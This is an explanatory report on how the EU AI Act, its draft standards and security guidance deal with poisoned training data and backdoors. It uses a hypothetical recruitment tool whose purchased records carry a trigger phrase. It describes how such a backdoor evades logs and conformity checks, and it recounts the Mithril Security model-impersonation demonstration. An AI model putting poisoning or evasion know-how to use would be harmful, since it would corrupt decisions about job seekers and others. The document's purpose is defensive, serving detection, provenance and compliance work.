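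The advantage of going without a standard is that the firm can adopt a newer defence than the standard describes. The drawback is that an authority may disagree about what was appropriate, and the firm would learn this only after it had built and sold the tool.

A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements, and its provider fulfils certain conditions. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amending regulation restates it to make it easier to find.

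If the standards bodies refuse a request from the Commission, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate standards, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards do.

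The Commission appears to have grounds to write common specifications, because JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 August 2025 set in M/613. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help the recruitment firm understand what the Commission expects, but wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

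### Who checks, and what a breach costs

In most cases the provider checks its own system. The recruitment firm would verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, check its technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, confirm that it developed the tool as documented, and then sign a declaration of conformity. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority.

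Self-assessment is a weak safeguard against poisoning, because a firm that hasn't noticed a backdoor will honestly declare that its tool complies. An outside assessor wouldn't necessarily do better, since ordinary performance tests would look normal to both. The firm's records matter more, because an authority would use them after a complaint to judge whether the firm had taken reasonable care with its purchased data.

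Providers of AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but some of these laws let a manufacturer that has applied them avoid an outside assessor. The amending regulation keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. If JTC 21 has not finished its standards by August 2028 and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, a toy maker whose product contains a high-risk safety component will not be able to use this option.

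National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules after a product is on sale. The Commission's AI Office does so instead when one company or corporate group developed both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. The recruitment firm downloaded someone else's model, so a national authority would supervise its system.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The amending regulation extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up. If the recruitment firm is small and has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. Penalties must be proportionate, and member states may use warnings and other non-monetary measures. A firm would be in breach for failing to meet the requirements, not simply because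 somebody poisoned its data.

The 2026 regulation also added fines for breaching a duty that matters for traceability. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it, setting out what information and technical access the supplier will give. The list does not mention datasets, so it is unclear whether the seller of the 20,000 records has to sign such an agreement. The firm would be wise to ask for one anyway, because otherwise the seller might refuse to say where the records came from.

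The duty does not apply to free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the firm's downloaded model counts as general-purpose, the firm seems to need a written agreement with the organisation that published it, even though anyone can download the file without contacting that organisation. A published licence and documentation may be enough, but the wording leaves this unclear.

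### Arguments over how Europe writes its standards

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards, aiming to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard.

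The objection to the fast track is that a public enquiry is worth much less if nobody has to act on the comments before publication. For example, a draft cybersecurity standard might cap the share of poisoned data, and a researcher might point out that the cap is far too loose for large datasets. Ordinarily, the committee could fix this before the vote. On the fast track, the cap would stay in the published standard, and if the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on it until a corrected version appeared. The small group is also a concern, because the experts who were already active are likely to be those whose employers could afford to send them to years of meetings.

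CEN and CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Working groups would still see each draft for final comments, the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and JTC 21 would start on the next version straight after publication. These safeguards address the worry about secrecy better than the worry about errors. The Commission's review is probably the stronger protection, since the Commission can decline to cite a standard with a known flaw. The dispute appears to have made little difference to EN 18286, because CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry shows that members held a formal vote after all. It will matter more for the cybersecurity and dataset standards, where an outdated technical limit could do real damage.

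Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. The Commission replied that the work needs people with industrial experience and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

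That survey doesn't settle much, because an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to find out. The Commission also conceded that it held no official statistics on participation. It had a better argument against applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, which would exclude companies that build AI. Publishing affiliations would exclude nobody, but the Commission answered mainly that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that any effect on their business model would need assessing.

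EU funding slightly narrows the gap between industry and other groups in standards work. The Commission pays the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, including AI. ANEC had experts in every JTC 21 working group, and a small-business organisation led the group responsible for risk management and quality management.

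The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, seems to have found the complaint at least partly persuasive. In a May letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she thanked the Commission for its detailed response and documents. By late November, she was asking it for more openness, as reported in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission has separately proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

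People also object to paying for documents that have legal effects. CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts, which have no legal effect. It argues that releasing drafts would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. So anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, while the recruitment firm may have to pay for a copy of the cybersecurity draft to prepare early. The Commission's position is reasonable as far as legal effects go, but less convincing for a small provider, which needs the drafts because the final versions are so late.

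Companies did not want to face requirements without the standards that explain them, and the postponement largely resolves that complaint. It does less for the people whom AI systems judge. Mondaq's article points out that a sandwich chain risks prosecution for mislabelling its food, while no equivalent regime covers the AI it uses to screen job applicants. The comparison is a little unfair, since data protection and anti-discrimination law already cover recruitment, but neither was written to address backdoors.

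Lawmakers say in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that simplification should not lower the Act's level of protection, but applicants will wait sixteen months longer for its rules on poisoned data. The Commission attributes the slow pace to the novelty and complexity of the work. It has limited means of hurrying CEN and CENELEC, which reported significant delays as early as September 2024. M/613 then gave them ten weeks to finish and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

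## Recording what a system did

Providers of high-risk systems particularly need a standard for event logs, because the AI Act explains the purposes of logging but gives little detail about which events to record. Article 12 requires automatic logging, so a recruiter's own notes on a hiring system would not satisfy it.

The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification". The second is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects customers' experience with the product to see whether it needs correcting. The third is helping deployers monitor the system while they use it.

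Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A system that keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft's Tay did, could arguably undergo such a change through poisoned feedback, and a log might show when its behaviour shifted. The recruitment tool is a harder case because its backdoor was there when it was sold, so its log has no clean earlier period for comparison.

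### Remote biometric identification

The Act lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Even this list leaves gaps for someone investigating a poisoned system. If a backdoor triggered by sunglasses stopped a wanted person from matching the watchlist, the minimum log would not include that person's image, because it covers only inputs that led to a match. An attacker could also remove or swap a photograph in the reference database without touching the model. The log must identify the database, but the Act doesn't specify whether it must identify the version.

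### How long to keep the logs

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software that compares a firm's documentation with the Act, cites Article 19 for the providers' minimum. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains the matching rule for deployers in Article 26(6). The period must also suit the system's intended use, and the institute advises keeping logs for longer if another law requires it.

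Suppose 50 employers use the recruitment tool and each receives 2,000 applications in six months. If the attacker has sold the phrase to 100 applicants, each employer sees about two of them, and two odd scores are unlikely to worry anybody. The pattern is visible only when someone combines the logs. The recruitment firm can do that easily if it runs the tool on its own servers. If the tool runs on the employers' computers, the firm has to ask 50 customers for their logs, and the earliest entries may already be gone.

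### The draft European standard

CEN opened its draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, for public comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, six months before the rules apply to recruitment tools. The draft uses "traceability" broadly to cover a system's whole history, but for Article 12 a note narrows the term to using the automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose.

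The poisoned recruitment tool would pass that test, because the version on the market already contained the backdoor and scoring applications is the tool's intended purpose. An inspector could fully reconstruct six months of its operation and correctly conclude that it had worked as sold.

The draft defines an event broadly, as any change of state or circumstances. This includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a nightly check of the model file that fails to run. Changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality measures also count. The draft then groups the events to log by purpose. The recruitment tool examples in the table are illustrations.

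| Group of events in the draft | Possible example for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Events that help to analyse hazardous situations (two related groups) | A plainly weak candidate receives a very high score |
| Events that may indicate a substantial modification | Somebody replaces the model file |
| Events for post-market monitoring | Average scores for one kind of job rise over several months |
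| Events that help deployers to monitor the system | A recruiter overrules a score |
| Events in remote biometric identification | None, because the tool does not identify people biometrically |

A provider decides how detailed its logs must be from the hazardous situations it has identified. A table of "traceability levels" in the draft adds requirements for situations with particular characteristics. If the possible harm is irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A wrongly rejected applicant may apply elsewhere, but can rarely get the same job once somebody else has it. If this counts as irreversible harm, the firm would have to keep its logs well beyond six months, since an applicant may take longer than that to find out why they were rejected.

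This approach depends on the provider identifying the relevant dangers. CEN treats a vulnerability in an AI system as a hazard only if the vulnerability is itself a source of harm. A backdoor that distorts hiring should be a hazard under this definition, because the draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. But a firm that has never considered poisoned training data will not account for that danger when it sets its level of traceability. The draft calls for continual reassessment of which events to log, though, so the firm would have a chance to correct the omission.

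### The international standard underneath

Much of the technical detail is in a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists it as a normative reference, so a provider following the draft also has to follow the parts of ISO/IEC 24970 that it cites. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which ISO and IEC supply the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the Act.

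The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is not yet published, and it is unclear whether the international edition is. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* entry also describes it as a final draft. The German standards body DIN now lists the standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international edition is out or close to it, but DIN still lists the European version as a final draft. The European version is planned for 14 June 2027, two weeks after the planned date of the standard that relies on it.

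The ISO/IEC (2025) draft divides the triggers for logging into three kinds: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Some of the triggers look relevant to poisoning, including unusual inputs, suspected attacks and model drift (a gradual change in a model's performance). The recruitment backdoor might set off none of them, because an application containing the phrase is otherwise ordinary and the model's parameters are not changing. According to a December 2025 summary by the German engineering association VDE, the information the draft calls for in the log is largely about errors: codes, severity, retries and recovery. A backdoor produces a wrong score without any software error.

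ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know which events are worth logging until a system is running, so they must document how they chose the events. They must also document what the system does if the log runs out of space.

### An entry from the recruitment tool

A log entry in the ISO/IEC draft can consist of a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and an indicator of severity. *ComplianceAtlas* also looks for an operator's identity, any risk flags and a link to the version of the system. The entry for an inflated score might contain the following:

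| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 70,412; 2028-02-14T09:31:07+01:00 |
| Source | Scoring component, tool version 3.2 |
| Event | Score produced |
| Model | Hash of the model file in use |
| Input | Reference to application 48213, held in a separate store, and a hash of its text |
| Output | 91 out of 100; ranked 2nd of 140 |
| User | Recruiter account R-07 |
| Severity and risk flags | Routine; none |
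| Link to the log's earlier entries | Hash of entry 70,411 |

The entry looks normal, and a person would have to open the application to see that the candidate is weak and the score is absurd.

### Making changes to the log visible

A log helps to settle a dispute only if nobody has altered it since. Article 12 doesn't require protection against tampering, although both drafts address it. A common technique is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the one before:

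h_i = H(event_i, h_(i−1))

H is the hash function, event_i is the content of entry *i*, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. In a toy version, each entry contains only a score, h_0 is 0, and H is the last three digits of 31 × score + 17 × previous hash. Suppose somebody changes the second score from 91 to 61.

| Entry | Original score | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
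| 1 | 64 | 984 | 984 |
| 2 | 91 | 549 | 619 |
| 3 | 58 | 131 | 321 |

An inspector who recomputes the hashes finds that they stop matching at the second entry. A three-digit hash would be easy to match by trial and error, so real chains use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The chain does not ensure that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the software records the wrong model version, or a recruiter works under a colleague's account, the chain preserves the mistake. It also does not protect the newest entries. If somebody deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still match, because no later hash depends on the missing entry.

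A compromised logger is worse, because whoever controls the logging software can leave events out before they reach the chain. They can also rebuild the chain after an alteration, replacing the stored hashes with 619 and 321 so that it is consistent again.

Keeping evidence outside the system helps with some of these problems. VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes its own framework for AI audit trails, which combines hash chains with digital signatures and regular publication of hashes to an outside log that accepts only additions. If the recruitment firm sent each employer the latest hash every evening, employers could detect a rebuilt chain or a removed entry, except among events since the last message. In a draft for another class of products, ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, asks for write-only log storage outside the system's environment, with backups. The log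 would still lack events that the software never recorded, but an employer could catch some of these by comparing the number of applications it received with the number of scores in the log.

The person who poisoned the supplier's records is unlikely to have access to the log or much reason to alter it. The recruitment firm has more reason to do so after a rejected applicant complains. A hash chain therefore mainly protects against a cover-up and does little to expose the poisoning.

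### What a log can reveal about poisoning

A firm can use a log to find the backdoor if the log covers enough cases and the firm kept the applications. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 applications from 50 employers contain the phrase. If recruiters marked 300 applications as scored far too high, and 40 of these contained the phrase, it would appear in 13% of the marked applications but only 0.1% of all applications. If the phrase were unrelated to the high scores, the firm would expect to find it less than once in the marked group.

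The firm can then test the suspicion by deleting the phrase from a logged application and scoring the rest with the same version of the model. If the score falls from 91 to 58, the phrase was responsible. The firm needs the old model file as well as the text to run this test, so the link between each entry and a model version matters.

It is doubtful that firms will have the text. Article 12 requires logs to include input data only for biometric matches, so the recruitment tool might comply even if it records just a score and a reference. *Traccia* (2026), for example, describes a logging platform that stores hashes of inputs and outputs and redacts sensitive information before saving anything. A hash can prove that an application produced in a dispute is the one the tool scored. But two applications that share a phrase have completely different hashes, so nobody can use the hashes to find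 that phrase. Redaction could also remove the trigger itself if the attacker had chosen something like the name of an invented employer.

Even a complete log cannot show which training record caused the inflated score, because the tool's log begins only after training and each entry can be traced only to a model version. appliedAI Institute recommends separate records for the earlier steps, including experiment tracking, which links a model to its training data, and a unique identifier for each version of a dataset. With those, the firm could trace the score to a set of 100,000 records but would need other methods to find the ones that caused it.

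Logs are much more useful when the poison is in a retrieval store. The ISO/IEC draft lists the use of stored or external data as something a system can log. If a company policy assistant records which documents it retrieved for each answer, an investigator can trace a false answer directly to the forged document.

### The people who use the scores

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises current logging for concentrating on the system and neglecting how people work with it. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, so a log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough for compliance when people and AI share the work. It proposes recording, among other things, when authority passes between person and system, when somebody checks the output, and who owns the final decision.

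Recruiter R-07 may have read the application that scored 91 and invited the candidate for a reason other than the score, or may have invited the ten highest scorers, in which case the backdoor determined who got an interview. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) adds that a person who delegates a great deal but catches errors in time may be a better overseer than one who delegates little and inspects nothing. An employer can't distinguish these two overseers using only a list of outputs.

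*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12, and that critics who want more have a stronger basis in Article 14, on human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. The wording of Article 12 supports this reading, because it requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. That clause would be largely redundant if every system had to log the same thing.

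The critics are probably wrong that a conventional log breaches Article 12, but they are right that a log can comply and still be poor evidence of oversight. Their practical case rests on a made-up hiring workflow and one real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The ISO/IEC draft covers some of what they want, because it counts a user's override as an event. The recruitment firm has its own reason to record overrides, since the phrase search depended on recruiters marking scores as too high.

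### Logs and data protection

The objection that detailed logs conflict with data protection gets stronger as logs record more about people. Job applications are full of personal data, and a log of recruiters' decisions contains data about employees. Under the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed to comply with the Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits only necessary processing. The Finnish cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, advises that organisations should generally not log sensitive personal data or the content of people's communications. Job applications may well include sensitive data, such as a mention of a disability or a trade union.

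*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) accepts that existing logs often help developers fix faults more than they help affected people get answers. It warns that retaining everything would not solve this and would let developers and auditors see private material they do not need. The paper recommends limits on what a log can be used for, access based on role, retention rules, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

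Data protection law can itself require logs. Rules set out by the Swiss data protection authority, EDÖB, call for a record of who processed personal data and when, kept for at least a year, separate from the main system and open only to those who need it for checks or repairs. But such a log can show who opened an application without containing a copy of it, so the rules resolve only part of the objection and leave the main conflict, which is over keeping the text.

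As in the sample entry, a reasonable compromise for the recruitment firm is to keep scores and references in the log and the applications in a separate store with tighter access. The firm could then delete the applications earlier than the scores. After that, it could no longer search the applications from that period for a shared phrase, so it needs to keep them long enough for complaints to arrive.

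If a hash-chained log contains the text itself, deleting one applicant's words breaks the chain at that entry. The VeritasChain Standards Organization proposes "crypto-shredding" to solve this. For the recruitment tool, the firm would encrypt each application with a separate key, compute the chain from the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the application had to be deleted. The chain would still match, and nobody could read the application unless a copy of the key had survived.

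## Recording where data and models came from

The recruitment firm can use an event log to trace an inflated score to the version of the model that produced it. To trace that version back to the supplier's 20,000 records, the firm needs documents that it wrote while building the tool. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write such documents but leaves much of the detail to them.

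### What a provider must document

Article 10 covers the data that providers use for training, validation and testing. Validation means comparing versions of a model during development. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must address, including "the origin of data", how the provider collected it, and preparation such as labelling, cleaning and merging. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors".

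Article 15 mentions poisoning and Article 10 doesn't, but a planted record is still an error under Article 10, because its very high score is the wrong label for an ordinary application. A firm that never checked its purchased labels would therefore have trouble showing that it had done its best. A firm that rescored a sample but happened to miss the planted records would be in a much better position.

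The firm could easily meet the duty to record where its data came from in a way that is useless after an attack. It could note that it bought 20,000 records from a supplier, then shuffle all 100,000 into one file. It would then not know which records came from the supplier. Article 10 does not clearly rule this out, but adding a column that names each record's source would prevent it.

Annex IV lists what must go in the technical documentation that a provider has to prepare before selling the system. For datasets, the documentation must cover provenance, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning. VDE's summary of the annex also lists versioning and traceability across the data's life. Providers must describe any pre-trained model they took from somebody else, such as the firm's downloaded model, and how they modified it. They must keep the documentation for ten years after the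 system goes on the market and event logs for at least six months.

Article 10 does not mention documents that a finished system retrieves, so a forged policy document in a retrieval store seems to fall outside its wording.

### What suppliers owe the provider

The firm's suppliers hold much of the information it has to document. The 2026 amendment added AI models, but not datasets, to the supplies that require a written agreement under Article 25(4), according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, nonetheless counts a specialised data provider among the suppliers that can influence a high-risk system's risks. The paper, from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, takes a fairly narrow view of suppliers' duties.

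Schnurr compares two ways for a provider to get information from its supply chain. The provider could make a separate agreement with every supplier, however remote, which is what Article 25(4) appears to describe. Or each company could ask only the company it buys from, and the answers would be passed down the chain. Schnurr prefers the second way, because a provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of. But the Act hardly regulates requests further up the chain. Suppose the recruitment firm's supplier had bought 5,000 of its records from a staffing agency. The firm could question the supplier, but if the supplier's own contract did not oblige the agency to answer, the firm could trace those records no further than the agency.

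Under Article 25(4), a supplier has to give the provider only what the provider needs to comply with the Act. Schnurr suggests that a provider may ask for more when the supplied input has more influence on the system's risks. The purchased records are a fifth of the firm's training data, so the firm could justify quite detailed questions, such as who was able to edit the files.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier of scored job applications would struggle to claim that it didn't know how buyers would use them, but the publisher of an open-weight model could claim this about its model, and on this reading it would owe the recruitment firm nothing. That would be practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which exempts open-source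 components from written agreements but excludes general-purpose models from that exemption.

An employer that puts its own name on the recruitment firm's tool, or substantially modifies it, replaces the firm as the tool's provider. The firm must then cooperate with the employer, which under the amended article includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes. If the firm had already discovered the phrase, it would have to disclose it.

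### What publishers of general-purpose models disclose

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of a model, including its training and testing process, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* page shows. They must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to INNOQ's plain-language guide, *Article 53*. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

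If the recruitment firm downloaded an open-source model without systemic risk, the exemption frees the publisher from preparing the information for downstream companies that Article 53 would otherwise require. But Article 25 still appears to require a written agreement in which the publisher promises the firm whatever information it needs. The firm can count only on the public summary.

That summary was designed with copyright holders in mind and helps them more than it helps anyone looking for poisoned data. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, and smaller companies may list fewer. If an attacker bought an expired domain or set up a small website, it would probably not be listed. A large news site where an attacker posted comments would be listed, but readers would learn only that the provider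 had scraped the site.

Fine-tuning does not normally turn the recruitment firm into the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies that modify a model take on the provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than fine-tuning on 100,000 job applications would need. The firm is still the provider of the high-risk system, so it must document the fine-tuning under Annex IV.

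### The draft dataset standard

JTC 21 is drafting a standard, prEN 18284, to add detail to Article 10. The project began in September 2024, according to a project record from DIN, the German standards body. The draft sets requirements for creating and managing datasets, and defines ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct they are. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes the scope as "any data" used with any AI technology, so the standard could cover the retrieval documents that Article 10 leaves out.

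*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlined the draft as it stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group responsible for it. One clause dealt with poisoned raw data and another with poisoned annotations, the labels that people add. Both would apply to the recruitment attacker, who wrote both the applications and their scores. In a clean-label attack, where the planted text does the damage and the labels are correct, only the raw-data clause would apply. Both clauses referred to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, for the substance, so a provider will also need that standard to know what to do about poisoning.

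Other parts of the outline covered the release, maintenance and retirement of a dataset, and the "semantic independence" of test data. Independence matters because a test set drawn from the same poisoned records as the training data helps hide the backdoor. Davenport asked for more contributions on governance and the life cycle, the parts that would cover provenance most fully.

According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group reviewed the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and planned to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, still showed the draft as under development. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that takes part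 in the committee, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the remaining standards.

That seems optimistic for the dataset draft. The quality management draft failed to win enough national votes in its public enquiry and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the ETUC newsletter. If the dataset draft entered its enquiry at the end of 2026 and moved as fast as the quality management draft did, CEN-CENELEC would not adopt it until the autumn of 2027.

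Until then, a provider can consult iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a 64-page overview by the same committee that maps existing standards without adding requirements. An international standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, also covers data quality processes. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* reports that China's market regulator announced at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted a data quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, apparently this one. The regulator called it an important basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. That description overstates the standard's status if it refers to the AI Act's legal presumption of conformity, because the Commission has so far cited only EN 18286.

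### Fixing a dataset's exact content

A provider can describe a dataset correctly and still not know whether the file in its storage is the one it described. It can check by recording a cryptographic hash of the file with the description and comparing the stored file's hash against it later. Anyone who hashes the same file with SHA-256 gets the same string of 64 characters. Altering a record changes the hash, but so does reordering the records, so the provider has to fix the order and format before hashing.

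A single hash can show that something changed but not what, and checking it requires the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The firm hashes each record, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a toy tree with four records, the hash of a record is the last three digits of 37 × score, and the hash of a pair is the last three digits of 31 × left + 17 × right.

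| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Scores 64, 91, 58 and 73 | 368, 367, 146, 701 |
| Pairs | 647, 443 |
| Root | 588 |

Suppose an inspector knows only the root, 588, and wants to check that the third record, with a score of 58, belongs to the dataset. The firm hands over that record, the hash of its neighbour (701) and the combined hash of the other pair (647). The inspector hashes the score to get 146, combines it with 701 to get 443, then combines 647 with 443 to get 588. If the firm had changed the score to 61, the same steps would give 085 instead of 588.

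Each level of the hash tree halves the number of hashes, so checking one of *n* records takes *k* hashes, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which 2^*k* is at least *n*. Checking one of 100,000 records takes 17 hashes, since 2^16 is 65,536 and 2^17 is 131,072. With SHA-256, those 17 hashes take up 544 bytes, and the inspector never sees the other 99,999 records.

This matters for personal data. If a job seeker suspected that the supplier had sold her application, the supplier could confirm it by showing her the record and 15 hashes, because its own dataset has only 20,000 records. Proving that the application was not in the dataset would be harder. One way is to sort the records before building the tree, then show two neighbouring records between which hers would have to fall.

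These checks can detect planted records only if the supplier computed the root before someone added them. If the supplier computed it when the data arrived and someone later added 100 records, the root would no longer match. If the supplier computed it just before delivery, the root would cover the planted records too, and every check would pass.

### Signing a model

An attacker who can replace a model file on a download site can probably replace the hash printed next to it as well. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher holds:

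signature = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, H(file), signature) → valid or invalid

H is the hash function. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a tool for signing machine learning models. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If somebody later replaces a file, the check fails. Publishers can use their own keys or a free service called Sigstore, which lets them log in with an existing account and gives them a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that accepts only additions, so publishers can notice if somebody else signs in their name.

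The person checking a signature has to know whose signature to expect. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited a language model to give a false answer about the first man on the Moon. To demonstrate the danger, it uploaded the model to the sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril could have put a valid signature on it, in its own name or the misspelt one, and only a user who required EleutherAI's signature would have noticed.

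If the recruitment firm had checked the signature on its downloaded model, it could rule out tampering between the publisher and its own servers. But the signature would still be valid if the model had acquired a backdoor from poisoned web pages in the publisher's training data.

### Listing the parts

Software companies use bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the components in a program, to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, which added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, which added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Both can link components, so that a model's entry points to the data that went into it.

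| Part of the recruitment tool | What its entry could hold |
|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Publisher, version, licence, hash, signature |
| The firm's own 80,000 applications | Dates, who scored them, Merkle root |
| The 20,000 purchased applications | Supplier, delivery date, contract, Merkle root |
| Training software | Versions and hashes |
| Finished model | Hash, with links to everything above |

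If a data supplier announced a break-in, every customer with a list of the data used in its products could search it and know within minutes which products contained the supplier's data. Customers could also compare Merkle roots to find out whether they had received the same file.

A tool can generate much of the component list for ordinary software by scanning the program, but nobody can identify a model's training data by examining its parameters. The reliability of the dataset entries therefore depends on the person who entered them, and a reader can't tell from the list when one is missing.

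Governments have begun to define what such a list should contain. In 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, led by Germany and Italy, published a shared, non-binding outline of a bill of materials for AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials from December 2027, but the requirement was written for ordinary software components and does not cover training datasets. The AI Act does not require a bill of materials by name, though one would provide much of the information required by Annex IV.

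### Guidance and actual practice

The most direct official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in May 2025 with the cybersecurity authorities of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They recommend that organisations buy data from reliable sources, track its provenance in a signed, append-only register, verify it with hashes and sign each authorised revision. For datasets that are only lists of web addresses, they advise whoever compiles the dataset to attach a hash to every item, which would stop the expired-domain attack described by Carlini and colleagues.

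The agencies also suggest that buyers ask dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no *known* compromised data. The recruitment firm's supplier could sign that in good faith, because it doesn't know that anyone planted anything. The certificate would still be of some use, because having to sign it would give the supplier a reason to check for compromised data, and the firm would have a stronger claim against the supplier if any were found later.

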